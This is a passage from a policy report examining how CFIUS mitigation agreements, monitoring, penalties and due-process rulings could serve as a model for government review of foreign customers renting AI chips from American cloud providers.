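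Such standing terms have a small precedent. When T-Mobile bought assets from the mobile carrier UScellular, it acknowledged that its existing security agreement with CFIUS would cover them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *T-Mobile-UScellular Deal Clears Trump Administration Foreign Review*. A cloud customer's existing conditions could likewise apply automatically to any chips it added, up to its limit.

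The eligibility tests would need changing too. Requiring three filings in three years would shut out every new customer, including the young AI companies most likely to need chips quickly. A cloud review could accept other evidence, such as two years of paid bills and audited ownership records. Orlin would still fail the Known Investor tests on ownership because its founder, a Chinese citizen, holds 60 percent of the shares. That is probably the right result, since the company deserves an individual review.

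Advance clearance would be less suitable for resellers. The government could approve a Malaysian reseller's owners in January and not know by June who was using the reseller's chips. An approved reseller would therefore have to name each customer that wanted more than a set amount of computing power, and that customer would need its own clearance.

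## Mitigation agreements and their monitoring

When CFIUS clears a deal on conditions, officials may have to check for years that the company meets them. A cloud review would need mitigation agreements too, for customers like Orlin Robotics, whose ownership may raise doubts that the agencies can't settle.

### From proposal to signature

CFIUS may use conditions only after it finds that other laws don't deal adequately with the risk and that the conditions will resolve it. It must also have good reason to expect that they will work and that officials can verify and enforce them. For example, a company's promise never to show a design to its foreign parent isn't enough unless the agencies can find out if the company breaks it.

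Once CFIUS has approved a set of terms, the agencies present them to the companies, which usually ask for changes. Under a Treasury rule published in November 2024, CFIUS can set a deadline for each reply. During a review, that deadline can be as short as three business days, according to Davis Polk's law-firm alert *Treasury finalizes rule expanding CFIUS monitoring and enforcement authority*. If the talks outlast the investigation, the companies generally withdraw and refile their notice.

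In 2025, CFIUS adopted mitigation measures for 25 notices, about 12 percent of the total. It cleared 15 of them after signing agreements with the companies. The other ten were mostly deals that the companies abandoned or that needed temporary protections during the review.

Treasury chooses the agencies that monitor each mitigation agreement. Since 2019 it has named itself and at least one other CFIUS member, and the other agency usually takes the lead because it knows the business better.

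A mitigation agreement takes the most work in its first months. The Government Accountability Office's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) describes an agreement that gave the company 14 days to nominate a security officer. The candidate had to be a US citizen with no other nationality, live in the United States and be eligible for a Secret-level clearance. The company may also have to write security policies and hire an auditor, all subject to the agencies' approval. If the agencies miss their own deadline for reviewing these choices, they may lose the chance to object.

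Most agreements have no end date. The agencies can amend or terminate one when circumstances change, for example if the foreign owner sells its stake or the company stops making the sensitive product. In 2025 they made material changes to four agreements or sets of conditions and ended 23. GAO had found that CFIUS had no committee-wide procedure for these decisions. It reports that CFIUS has since adopted one and that its members agreed to consider every two years whether each agreement is still necessary.

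### The usual terms

The terms depend on the risk. For a foreign-owned maker of infrared sensors, they might work like this:

- Only people on an approved list may see the sensor designs.
- The designs stay on a computer network with no connection to the parent company's.
- The factory and certain equipment stay in the United States.
- A security officer whom the government has approved oversees compliance, and a security director sits on the board.
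- Foreign visitors need approval before they enter the factory.
- An outside auditor checks all this and reports to the agencies.

If the military depends on the sensors, the company may also have to keep making them for a set period and warn the government before it stops. The Defense Department finds agreements about supply fairly easy to monitor, since its staff may only need to verify that the company still makes the product. Agreements about data take more work because they include technical restrictions that someone has to test.

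The auditors examined 19 agreements, too few to be representative. Of these, 17 required the company to appoint people who met specific criteria, 16 let officials enter and inspect, 11 called for particular policies or procedures, and eight required an outside auditor or monitor. The company pays for the outside auditor, who checks a past period, or the monitor, who works alongside the company continuously.

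### How the agencies check

Monitoring agencies rely heavily on people inside the company. CFIUS expects security officers and directors to act in the national security interest, stay in frequent contact with the agencies and meet them without other company representatives. But the company employs the security officer, who may find it awkward to report a superior.

On a site visit, officials interview executives and ordinary staff, inspect records and test who can enter rooms or log in to systems. They often bring specialists, such as Navy engineers or Army chemists. CFIUS made 40 visits in 2025, down from 79 in 2024. At the 2025 rate, an even schedule would cover each of its 234 agreements and sets of conditions about once every six years, but the agencies visit complicated or troubled companies more often and some simple cases not at all.

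CFIUS had about five active mitigation agreements to monitor in 2000 and almost 230 by the end of 2022. The Defense Department wanted each of its case officers to handle no more than 15 agreements, but GAO found that they had about 27 each. Treasury officials thought visits should generally happen at least once a year, but for many agreements they were managing about one every three years. The Energy Department sometimes declined to lead monitoring in its own field because it lacked staff.

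Treasury's CFIUS staff, including those who review new deals, grew from 88 full-time positions in fiscal 2023 to 122 in fiscal 2024, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service.

### Policy or caseload?

CFIUS now clears far fewer deals with mitigation than it did a few years ago. The clearance figures below come from Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026), a law-firm review. The totals come from Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025 Key Takeaways* (2026), and the terminations come from MLex.

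| Year | Notices | Cleared with mitigation | Share | Agreements terminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 286 | 41 | 14% | 16 |
| 2023 | 233 | 35 | 15% | 15 |
| 2024 | 209 | 16 | 8% | 25 |
| 2025 | 207 | 15 | 7% | 23 |

The share of notices cleared with mitigation halved in 2024, under President Biden, and barely moved in 2025. President Trump's America First Investment Policy, issued in February 2025, therefore came too late to explain the drop. In that memorandum, the White House (2025) promised to stop using open-ended mitigation agreements for investments from adversary countries. It also wanted agreements in general to consist of "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time".

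The number of filings doesn't explain the drop either, because notices fell by only about 10 percent in 2024, while clearances with mitigation fell by more than half. The mix of cases may have changed, or the agencies may have become more selective about which risks needed an agreement, but the published figures don't show which. The law firm A&O Shearman, in its own *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, expects that the share of cases with mitigation could rise in 2026 as CFIUS finishes cases that companies withdrew and refiled.

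Policy probably had more effect on site visits, which fell by nearly half from 2024 to 2025. The 43-day shutdown in 2025 took up only about 12 percent of the year, so it can't account for a drop that large. But 2024 is a misleading baseline because the Biden administration was pushing compliance that year. MLex puts the average for the other four years in its comparison at 39 visits, almost exactly the 2025 figure.

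The Trump administration has not entirely given up long-lasting conditions. When it allowed Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel, it took a "golden share", which gives the government a say over certain company decisions. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) calls this a significant development in CFIUS mitigation. The promise about adversary countries didn't apply because Nippon Steel is Japanese, but the share is a continuing condition rather than an action that a company can complete.

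### Violations and penalties

The largest CFIUS penalty so far is T-Mobile's $60 million settlement in 2024. The company had signed a mitigation agreement in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint. According to CFIUS, it failed to take appropriate measures to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data between August 2020 and June 2021, and it didn't report some of the incidents promptly. CFIUS concluded that this had harmed national security and sent T-Mobile a notice of penalty in 2023.

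Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024) reports T-Mobile's milder account. The company said that technical problems in combining its systems with Sprint's affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, and that the data never left the law enforcement community. It also said it had reported the problem in time, which contradicts CFIUS's finding. CFIUS has not released enough evidence for outsiders to resolve the dispute.

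The fine equaled about two days of T-Mobile's 2024 profit, so the publicity may have hurt the company more than the money did. CFIUS lists nine penalties since 2018, totaling about $91 million, and T-Mobile's is two thirds of that. The list is probably incomplete, because it includes four penalties for 2024, while a Mondaq summary of CFIUS's annual report for that year gives five.

Two other cases from 2024 involved failures to maintain or set up the required protections. In one, a company's majority shareholders removed all its independent directors, which left the board without a security director and its security committee unable to function. The company paid $8.5 million. In the other, the companies failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when the sale closed. They agreed to pay $18 million, part of which CFIUS could waive, and the foreign buyer agreed to sell its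 interest in the subsidiary.

Many violations lead to no fine. For a minor first offense, the agencies may send a letter, which can count against the company if it breaks the rules again. Treasury officials told GAO that most violations were minor or technical, such as late reports.

All CFIUS members must agree before it imposes a fine. Officials complained to GAO that agreement was hard to reach, partly because nobody had written down the steps, and that this delayed action. By April 2025 Treasury had drafted a procedure, but the members had not approved it. The November 2024 rule raised the basic maximum fine for each violation from $250,000 to $5 million, and CFIUS can impose a larger fine when the deal or the American business is worth more.

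Colin Costello, a lawyer and former intelligence representative to CFIUS, told MLex that the government learns of most violations because companies report them. Self-reporting works for an established company that wants to stay on good terms with the government. A customer that rented chips under a false name would have no reason to report itself, so a cloud review would depend much more on the provider.

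### Team Telecom and China Telecom Americas

Team Telecom monitored its older agreements much less closely. In June 2020 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Threats to U.S. Networks*, a report on Chinese state-owned carriers. Team Telecom had security agreements with two of them, China Telecom Americas and ComNet, and had visited each company only twice in more than ten years. It had no agreement to enforce with China Unicom Americas. The subcommittee blamed a shortage of staff and the lack of formal authority, which President Trump had begun to remedy with his April 2020 order.

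In a 2007 letter of assurances, China Telecom Americas promised, among other things, to take all practicable measures to prevent unauthorized access to American customers' records. In April 2020 the Justice Department and other agencies asked the FCC to revoke the company's licenses. They accused it of making inaccurate statements to the government about where it kept those records and to the public about its cybersecurity.

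The FCC revoked China Telecom Americas' Section 214 authorizations in October 2021, though the company kept some other business in the United States. The FCC found that the company had willfully broken two of the five provisions in its mitigation letter. It also concluded that the Chinese government could exploit, influence and control the company, and that further mitigation would not solve the problem. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2022.

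The assurances helped the government build a case by giving it something specific to prove. But 14 years passed between the letter and the revocation, and the agencies could not have learned much from two visits about who was looking at the records.

The Justice Department now expects more of companies under national security agreements, both at Team Telecom and at CFIUS. Wiley's *Department of Justice Announces Increased Monitoring and Enforcement of National Security Agreements*, a law-firm alert, says companies should expect to need security officers with enough resources and direct access to senior management. They may also have to arrange independent checks on their compliance.

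### TikTok and Oracle

The plan for TikTok was the most ambitious attempt to use a cloud provider as a safeguard. TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, bought the American-focused video app Musical.ly in 2017 without filing with CFIUS, and later merged it into TikTok. CFIUS opened a review in 2019. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its American TikTok business, but the order never took full effect, and talks over a mitigation agreement continued under President Biden.

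The Supreme Court's case file includes a redacted draft of the agreement, dated August 23, 2022 (U.S. Supreme Court, 2024). TikTok would have set up a separate American subsidiary, with government-approved directors, to control American users' data. Oracle, an American cloud company, would have stored the data and run the app on its own servers. It would also have inspected the source code and built the version of the app that Americans downloaded, so that ByteDance couldn't add changes Oracle hadn't seen. If TikTok broke certain terms, the government could have ordered it to shut down in the United States.

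TikTok began carrying out much of the plan on its own and said it had spent more than $2 billion. The government still rejected the plan and told ByteDance in 2023 that it would have to sell the app. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it.

In defending the law, the Justice Department (2024) argued that the proposed agreement was inadequate because some American data would still go to China and ByteDance's leaders would keep their influence over the American business. Officials also doubted that anyone could monitor the software, which had about two billion lines of constantly changing code. They said Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years. The agreement would therefore have depended on trust in ByteDance that the government did not have.

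TikTok disputed parts of this description and argued that the agreement was a less drastic way to protect Americans than a forced sale. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the law. According to the opinion, as quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation, officials had held dozens of meetings and considered scores of drafts, and the court would not override their assessment. AEI, a think tank, notes how much the judges deferred to the government on whether Oracle's servers offered enough protection. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that the plan would have failed, and mainly establishes that the government was entitled to refuse it.

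The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly put off enforcing it and approved the outline of a deal that September. In January 2026 ByteDance completed a joint venture for the American business. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each took 15 percent, and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent. The venture stores American data on Oracle's servers and retrains the recommendation algorithm on that data. According to Silver Lake, Oracle also helps the venture check the source code as its "Trusted Security Partner".

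According to Fortune (2026), this arrangement closely resembles ByteDance's plan from years earlier. The main difference is that ByteDance no longer holds a majority stake. Checking two billion lines of code is no easier than before. Oracle also now owns part of the company it inspects, which builds in the kind of conflict of interest that CFIUS agreements often require companies to avoid or disclose when choosing outside monitors.

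Oracle would have been well placed to check where TikTok's data was stored and who could access it, but much less able to tell what the software was doing. An ordinary cloud provider would have the same difficulty with a customer's programs, and usually has no right to read them.

### Terms for a foreign cloud customer

Most CFIUS mitigation terms have a rough equivalent for rented chips. Some of these equivalents would be easier to enforce than the originals, because the provider controls the equipment.

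| Term | What it would require | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named users | Only approved people may log in, each with a physical security key | Log-in records | An approved user can run programs for someone else |
| Compute cap | A limit on the number of chips and the total hours of use | Billing records | The customer can rent more from another provider |
| Logs | The provider records log-ins, chip use and data transfers | Spot checks by an auditor | The records don't reveal what a model is for |
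| No resale | The customer may not pass its computing power on to others | Contracts, accounts and unexpected log-in locations | Resale can look like an ordinary online service |
| Audit | An outside auditor examines the customer's project and records | The auditor's report | A customer abroad can hide records |
| Cutoff | The provider suspends the account if the customer breaks the terms | A test of the procedure | The customer may already have downloaded the model |

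The CFIUS test of whether officials can verify compliance is a good way to choose between these terms. The cap is easy to verify because the provider has to measure usage to bill for it. A promise not to use the finished model for military purposes could not be verified on its own, because neither the provider nor the agencies could see what happened to the model in another country.

The cap should cover the amount of computing as well as the number of chips. Orlin's order for 4,000 H100s over six months comes to:

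4,000 × 24 hours × 182 days ≈ 17.5 million chip-hours

If government engineers estimated that a warehouse-robot model needed no more than 5 million, the agreement could set the limit there and let Orlin ask for more if it explained why. This limit would count hours as well as speed, unlike the one in the November 2026 rule.

The cutoff term improves on its CFIUS counterpart more than any other term does, because a cloud provider can suspend an account without going to court. By contrast, the Justice Department had to sue the Chinese company Suirui in February 2026 to enforce a presidential order to sell Jupiter Systems, an American firm, as Dechert reports. The provider could also hold large outgoing files until the auditor had checked them, but a vision model may take up only a few gigabytes, which Orlin could easily hide in ordinary traffic.

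The conditions on a cloud customer would end with the rental, except for any promises about the finished model. A cloud review would therefore leave fewer "zombie" agreements, Costello's term for those that stay in force after the risk has gone. The agencies would need a quick way to amend active agreements, since a customer may want to add an engineer or change data centers every few weeks.

### Who should sign

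The provider is the obvious party to sign the mitigation agreement because American courts have jurisdiction over it, which is also why it would be the better filer. It can also measure chip use, keep the logs and close the customer's account. The customer may have nothing within the courts' jurisdiction except its unfinished work and any money it has paid in advance.

A provider can't guarantee how a customer will behave. If it were liable for everything Orlin did, it would probably refuse all doubtful customers, including harmless ones, but with no liability it would have little reason to look closely at a customer that paid on time. It makes sense to hold the provider responsible for what it can control or observe, such as the cap, the log-ins and prompt reporting of anything suspicious.

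Orlin should also sign, agreeing not to resell the chips and accepting audits and a possible cutoff in advance. The agencies could require a deposit in an American bank, which Orlin would forfeit if it broke the terms. A deposit of 10 percent on a $35 million rental would be $3.5 million, which would matter to a start-up but wouldn't deter a hostile government that badly wanted the model. The Malaysian reseller would need to sign too, since it holds the account and the provider would otherwise have no direct agreement with Orlin.

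The provider should not be the only monitor, because it earns money from every hour the customer rents. An agency-approved auditor would have less reason to overlook a problem, particularly if the agencies could replace it.

### The cost of monitoring

The government doesn't publish the cost of monitoring a mitigation agreement, but the caseloads allow a rough estimate. Suppose a case officer costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, and two agencies share each agreement, as they do at CFIUS. With 15 agreements per officer, the Defense Department's target, the cost is:

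2 × $250,000 ÷ 15 ≈ $33,000 per agreement per year

At the caseload of 27 agreements that Defense officers actually handled, the cost per agreement falls to about $19,000, but each agreement gets less attention. Neither figure includes technical experts, travel, or the company's own spending on security staff, lawyers and auditors. The company's spending could easily be several times as much.

The hypothetical provider with a million foreign customers would generate 1,000 cases. If 7 percent of them ended in an agreement, as at CFIUS in 2025, the agencies would have 70 agreements to monitor, which would cost about $2.3 million a year. If half did, the agencies would have 500 to monitor, which would cost about $17 million a year and require about 67 officers for one provider. The higher figure may be more realistic, because only doubtful cases would reach the agencies.

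CFIUS caseloads probably understate the work that agreements with cloud customers would require, because an agreement takes the most effort at the start and many rentals would end before the quieter phase. The agencies could save time by using standard terms for most customers and having the provider's systems report usage automatically, so that officers reviewed only the exceptions.

The expense would be easy to justify for Orlin, whose six-month rental is worth about $35 million at $2 per chip per hour. Even a $250,000 audit would add less than 1 percent to the cost. But a customer that rented 512 chips for a week would pay about $172,000, which is less than the price of that audit. For rentals of that size, the agencies would have to rely on the cap, the logs and the cutoff.

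## Consistency between cases and political direction

A company that accepts strict conditions from CFIUS can't find out whether the committee asked less of a competitor in a similar position. If Orlin Robotics agreed to a limit of 5 million chip-hours, it might want to know whether another Singapore start-up with a Chinese founder got 10 million. It would also want to know whether a change of policy in Washington could undo its approval.

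### What outsiders can see

CFIUS publishes yearly totals but rarely explains why it cleared or opposed a particular deal. Its annual report counts notices by the investor's country but doesn't give outcomes by country, so readers can learn how many notices Chinese investors filed in 2025 but not how many of those deals CFIUS cleared, or on what terms.

Some of this secrecy is justified. Companies give CFIUS trade secrets and merger plans, and they would be less willing to file voluntarily if competitors could read them. Intelligence agencies also have sources to protect. But secrecy would also hide a careless decision or a political favor.

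The best-known cases are a poor sample for judging whether CFIUS is consistent. Nine of the 11 presidential prohibitions involved buyers with Chinese owners or backers, and the exceptions were Broadcom, then based in Singapore, and Nippon Steel. That pattern could reflect a greater threat from Chinese buyers, a stricter standard for them, or both. Distinguishing between these explanations would require details of the deals that CFIUS cleared.

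Researchers have had to use public data as a substitute for CFIUS's decisions. *The Political Economy of Inward FDI* (Tingley et al., 2015) examined more than 500 Chinese attempts to buy American companies between 1999 and 2014. It found that political opposition was more likely when the target was in a security-sensitive industry, when the target's industry was in economic trouble, or when China restricted American buyers in the same industry. The last two conditions have little to do with security. But the study measured opposition rather than CFIUS's decisions, so it is only indirect evidence of how the committee treats similar cases.

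The FCC's orders on Chinese carriers are much easier to compare, because anyone can read them and see whether the FCC changed its standard. The executive branch opposed China Mobile's application because the company's ownership exposed it to "exploitation, influence, and control by the Chinese government". The FCC agreed and relied on the same concerns when it later revoked China Telecom Americas' licenses. The D.C. Circuit traced this reasoning from one case to the next in a 2023 opinion on two smaller Chinese-owned carriers.

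The FCC's decisions are consistent partly because its reasoning applies to almost any company that the Chinese government owns. The FCC could therefore reach the same result each time without relying heavily on what each carrier had done.

Commerce's ICTS office explained its two bans on individual companies very differently. For Kaspersky, it published its main evidence and its answers to the company's arguments. The second ban, on the internet carrier RETN, came in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Final Determination* (2026) cites "undue and unacceptable risks" but gives no facts about RETN's owners or conduct.

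The RETN ban is severe. From January 1, 2027, the company may not carry internet traffic, provide private networks or connect data centers and cloud services in the United States or for Americans. It must also remove all its equipment from American networks by that date, which is five weeks after BIS filed the notice.

RETN says it is a British company and that the decision rests on factual errors, according to Mok (2026) in *U.S. Commerce Announces Restrictions on U.K.-based Telecom Backbone Provider RETN*, and it plans to challenge the ban. A British newspaper alleged in 2024 that RETN had won Russian state contracts from agencies controlled by sanctioned people, but nobody outside the government knows whether Commerce relied on anything similar. Commerce probably told RETN more in private, since its rules entitle a company to the factual basis for an initial determination. Other carriers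 with Russian-born founders still can't tell what they would have to change to avoid the same treatment.

The RETN case number, ICTS-2025-006, suggests that the office opened at least six cases in 2025. The public doesn't know what happened to most of them.

| Decision | What the government publishes | What the company can learn |
|---|---|---|
| CFIUS clears a deal | Yearly totals | The result and any conditions |
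| The President prohibits a deal | A short order with little evidence | The unclassified evidence |
| The FCC revokes a license | A long order with reasons | The allegations and the unclassified evidence |
| Commerce bans a supplier under its ICTS powers | The terms of the ban, and sometimes the reasons | The factual basis for the initial determination |
| Commerce shelves an ICTS case | Usually nothing | Possibly nothing |

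Consistency at CFIUS would be hard to judge even if every case file were open, because a sensor maker and a port operator have so little in common. Cloud rentals should be easier to compare. If two companies each ask to rent 2,000 H100s and each has a 40 percent Chinese shareholder, the agencies ought to be able to explain why they approved one and not the other.

### What the courts require

The main court ruling on CFIUS is the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four small companies in 2012 to build wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy training range. CFIUS restricted its access to the sites and stopped construction, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

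The law bars courts from reviewing the President's decision to block a deal. But Crowell's *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014), a law-firm alert, explains that the judges still let Ralls challenge the process under the Constitution. They held that the government had taken Ralls' property without due process. According to Wiley's *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014), another alert, the government should first have notified Ralls of the official action, let it see the unclassified evidence, and given it a chance to rebut that evidence.

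Ralls had also claimed unequal treatment, because other foreign-owned turbines already stood in the area. The trial court dismissed that claim, and Ralls didn't appeal it. The appeals ruling therefore gave companies a right to see and answer evidence, but no right to the same result as a similar buyer. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

The FCC gave China Telecom Americas more of a hearing than Ralls got, though entirely in writing. Edwards (2023), writing for the court that upheld the revocation, noted two rounds of written submissions and one of public comments. The company called the FCC's concerns speculative, but the court accepted the agencies' evidence that China might use its technology companies for spying and sabotage.

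The agencies also had classified evidence from foreign-intelligence surveillance, and China Telecom fought in a separate case to see it. The FCC had written in its order that this evidence supported its findings but was "not necessary" to them. The court upheld the revocation without considering the classified evidence, so the dispute over disclosure became moot, as JURIST's *US appeals court rejects China state-owned company’s challenge to FCC revocation* (2022) reports. The FCC's approach is a good one to copy because justifying a decision from unclassified evidence gives the company evidence it can answer and makes the decision easier for a court to uphold.

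In *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the FCC's power to issue licenses implied a power to revoke them, rejecting the company's argument that the law allowed only issuing them. The court also found the FCC's security reasons reasonable and supported by substantial evidence, which is a much lower standard than proof of wrongdoing by the company. If Congress creates a permit for cloud customers, it could avoid a similar dispute over revocation by stating how the government may withdraw one.

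A foreign cloud customer would probably get much less help from the courts than Ralls did. Ralls was an American corporation that already owned the wind-farm companies. A foreign company with no property or presence in the United States generally has no right to due process, and a customer still waiting for approval hasn't lost anything it owned. The American provider could sue instead, but it might not want to fight the government over one customer.

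The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on court review of federal agencies. If Congress put cloud vetting into that act, as the Remote Access Security Act would, a refused customer and its provider might have few ways to challenge the refusal in court besides constitutional claims.

### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

Nippon Steel's $14.9 billion bid for U.S. Steel was the most public test of whether CFIUS reviews depend on politics. The companies announced the deal in December 2023, before an election in which both parties were competing hard for Pennsylvania, where U.S. Steel has its headquarters. The steelworkers' union opposed the deal. By March 2024, while CFIUS was still reviewing it, President Biden and Donald Trump had publicly opposed it too.

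After CFIUS failed to agree, Biden blocked the purchase on January 3, 2025. In the order, he cited credible evidence that Nippon Steel might threaten national security, but he didn't describe that evidence. The companies sued, arguing that Biden had decided the case in advance for political reasons. In April, President Trump told CFIUS to review the deal again. On June 13 he allowed it on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, and the sale closed five days later. No court decided whether politics had driven Biden's order.

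The deal involved the same buyer and steelmaker in June as in January, but the terms had improved. Nippon Steel promised about $11 billion of investment by 2028, up from $2.7 billion in 2024. It also accepted the golden share, which lets the President block certain plant closures or a move of the headquarters from Pittsburgh. If the worry was that Nippon Steel would let American steel production shrink, these terms could have resolved it.

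But press reports at the time said that Nippon Steel had offered the government a veto over cuts in production capacity before Biden decided. That makes the change in terms look smaller and the change of president more important. The published record doesn't show whether CFIUS judged the threat differently the second time, or what would have satisfied Biden.

### The inquiry into Chinese carriers

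The case of the Chinese carriers' cloud and internet businesses never reached a public decision. The FCC's orders against China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom had not made them leave the US. According to Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026), the carriers could keep their equipment, data center space and private links to other networks.

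In 2020 the Justice Department referred China Mobile, China Telecom and Alibaba to Commerce over their American cloud services, according to Reuters' *US investigates China Telecom, China Mobile for security risks* (2024). Officials feared that the companies could pass customers' personal information and trade secrets to the Chinese government, or cut off Americans' access to their own data. Commerce later added China Unicom to the inquiry and began looking at the companies' points of presence, which are sites where a carrier keeps equipment and connects with other networks.

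By June 2024, Commerce had subpoenaed the three carriers and finished risk analyses of China Mobile and China Telecom, but it had made less progress on China Unicom. Commerce was particularly concerned about a Silicon Valley data center that China Mobile partly owned. Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud expert, told Reuters that a data center's owner can tamper with customers' servers much more easily than a company that only leases space.

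Reuters found no evidence that the carriers had deliberately given sensitive American data to Beijing or done anything else wrong. The case against them, like the one against Kaspersky, was based on what they could do.

Commerce later planned to ban China Telecom's American operations and the American internet businesses of China Unicom and China Mobile. In February 2026, Reuters reported, in an article carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that the administration had shelved these plans ahead of an April meeting between President Trump and President Xi Jinping. According to the article, the administration had also shelved limits on Chinese equipment in American data centers, a ban on sales of TP-Link's routers, and a ban on Chinese electric trucks and buses.

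The trade truce of October 2025 seems to have been a turning point. Two of Reuters' sources said leaders afterward told staff in the ICTS office to "focus on Iran and Russia". But the truce can't be the only explanation, because Reuters also reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, had already moved slowly on the measures for much of 2025, citing the need for support from the White House and the Secretary of Commerce. The sources were anonymous, and Commerce said only that it was actively using its powers against foreign technology threats.

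### The departures of January 2026

Elizabeth Cannon, a former prosecutor who had led the ICTS office since the Biden administration, resigned under pressure in January 2026, while these measures were on hold. *Trump administration pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles, sources say* (Freifeld and Shepardson, 2026) reports that officials would have reassigned her if she had stayed, and that they planned to give the job to a political appointee. A BIS spokesperson said the staffing changes would strengthen the office. Shortly before she resigned, Commerce had dropped a plan to restrict Chinese drones.

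One of Cannon's deputies had gone on administrative leave shortly before, according to *Warner, Warren Press Commerce Secretary Lutnick on Reportedly Pushing Out Key Officials* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Warner and Elizabeth Warren, both Democratic senators, asked who had ordered the dismissals and whether they had slowed any investigations. In *Rep. Dingell Letter to Commerce on BIS Firings* (2026), Dingell asked whether Commerce had paused or narrowed any cases since the changes. Members of Congress had to ask because Commerce does not publish a list of its open investigations.

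Sherman (2026) points out in *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* that the office had by then used its main powers only twice, against Kaspersky and on connected vehicles. Its 2024 priorities included infrastructure as a service and advanced cloud services. Sherman, who worked on a related program at the Justice Department, argues that the administration gutted the office and that the damage will be hard to undo because more technology that poses risks will be in place by the time anyone acts.

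Reuters' sources expected the new director to be Katelyn Christ, a political appointee who had already worked in the office. One source said Christ could revive some of the measures if relations with China soured. The RETN ban, which Kessler himself signed, suggests that the office can still finish a case. But the allegations against RETN involve Russia, so the ban also fits the reported instruction to staff.

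The government has been strict with China in some areas. In July 2026 the FCC refused a license to Digitalsystem Technology, an American company with Chinese links, according to Reuters' *FCC denies US firm with Chinese links approval to provide telecoms services* (2026). The FCC has also proposed to stop American carriers from connecting their networks to those of the big Chinese carriers. China Unicom's American subsidiary and an American trade group objected, according to Qi's *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The subsidiary argued that the ban would fracture an important part of the world's communications network. They could object before the FCC decided because it had published its proposal, whereas nobody outside the government could comment on the plans that Commerce shelved.

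On November 19, 2026, the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from getting American phone numbers directly (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). The BIS rule on remote access to AI chips took effect the same day, and Xi hosted Trump at a summit in Shenzhen that week. China's commerce ministry called the FCC's vote "malicious" and said the agency's recent moves ran counter to what the two presidents had agreed (*China slams US ban on telecom companies*, 2026).

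A summit therefore doesn't always stop a measure against Chinese companies. The security evidence alone would still have been a poor guide to how a Chinese carrier would be treated in 2026, because the FCC tightened its restrictions while Commerce held back from acting against much the same companies.

### Diplomacy or a bargaining chip?

One can reasonably argue for shelving the carrier bans. A president is responsible for trade and foreign policy as well as security, and China can do real damage by restricting exports of rare earths, minerals that many electronics factories depend on. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told Reuters that China sees an end to new technology restrictions as part of stable relations, and that its leverage "ties the president's hands". If banning three carriers would have cut off American factories' supply of rare-earth magnets, a reasonable president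 could have decided to wait.

The law allows that choice, because the Secretary of Commerce may ban a supplier that poses an "undue or unacceptable" risk but doesn't have to. How much risk is acceptable depends partly on the cost of removing it. Voters can also hold a president, but not a career official, responsible for such a choice.

Critics reply that other governments will learn from the decision to shelve the measures. If Beijing can get security measures shelved by threatening to restrict its mineral exports, it has a reason to do so again. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that the United States was trying to escape China's leverage over rare earths while letting it gain new leverage in telecommunications, data centers and AI. Alper's *Democrats take aim at Trump for shelving China tech measures* reports that Warner accused the administration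 of putting security second to deals.

Members of both parties are concerned about the carriers, though Alper's critics were all Democrats. *Stranger Pings*, a bipartisan House report released by the Select Committee on China in August 2026, concluded that the three carriers remained a risk and that the FCC could not remove their equipment. The committee wants Congress to broaden the powers of Team Telecom and the ICTS office over private contracts that involve foreign-controlled infrastructure. But new powers might not help much, since Commerce already had enough authority to plan the bans that were shelved.

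Both readings fit the known facts, and the information needed to choose between them isn't public. If Commerce's analysts still considered the carriers dangerous and the President accepted the danger to get a trade deal, that was an ordinary political decision, whether or not it was wise. If officials softened or suppressed the analysis to make the decision easier, the government could no longer know what it was giving up. The reported order to concentrate on Iran and Russia is somewhat worrying because it could lead analysts to stop studying China, leaving them unable to warn officials about it.

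The secrecy also favors inaction. A company can challenge a ban in court, and the judges will want to see reasons. When an agency quietly drops a case, there is no order to challenge, and courts generally don't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

### What a cloud statute could secure

Published criteria would be the easiest protection to write into law. Congress could require the agencies to publish the amount of computing power that triggers a review, the ownership shares that count against a customer, and the standard conditions for each level of risk. Providers could then sort most customers themselves. The agencies would need to keep some warning signs secret, such as the names of suspected shell companies, and to retain some discretion for unusual cases. But they should have to explain in the case file any departure from the published criteria.

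Recorded reasons would matter more in difficult cases. A statute could entitle the customer and the provider to a short written explanation of any refusal, based on unclassified evidence where possible, and ten days to respond. This would extend the main protections from *Ralls* to companies that the Constitution probably doesn't cover. Even if Congress put the review into export-control law, it could also let providers appeal to a court.

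The FCC's practice of publishing the whole case would not suit most cloud customers, since a rental can reveal what a company is developing. The agencies could instead publish anonymous summaries after a year. One might read, "A robotics company in Singapore with a Chinese majority owner requested 4,000 chips for six months. It was approved for 5 million chip-hours with an outside audit." Providers would learn more about the real standard from a few dozen of these than from a yearly total. A rival might still guess who a very large customer was, so the agencies would have to withhold some summaries.

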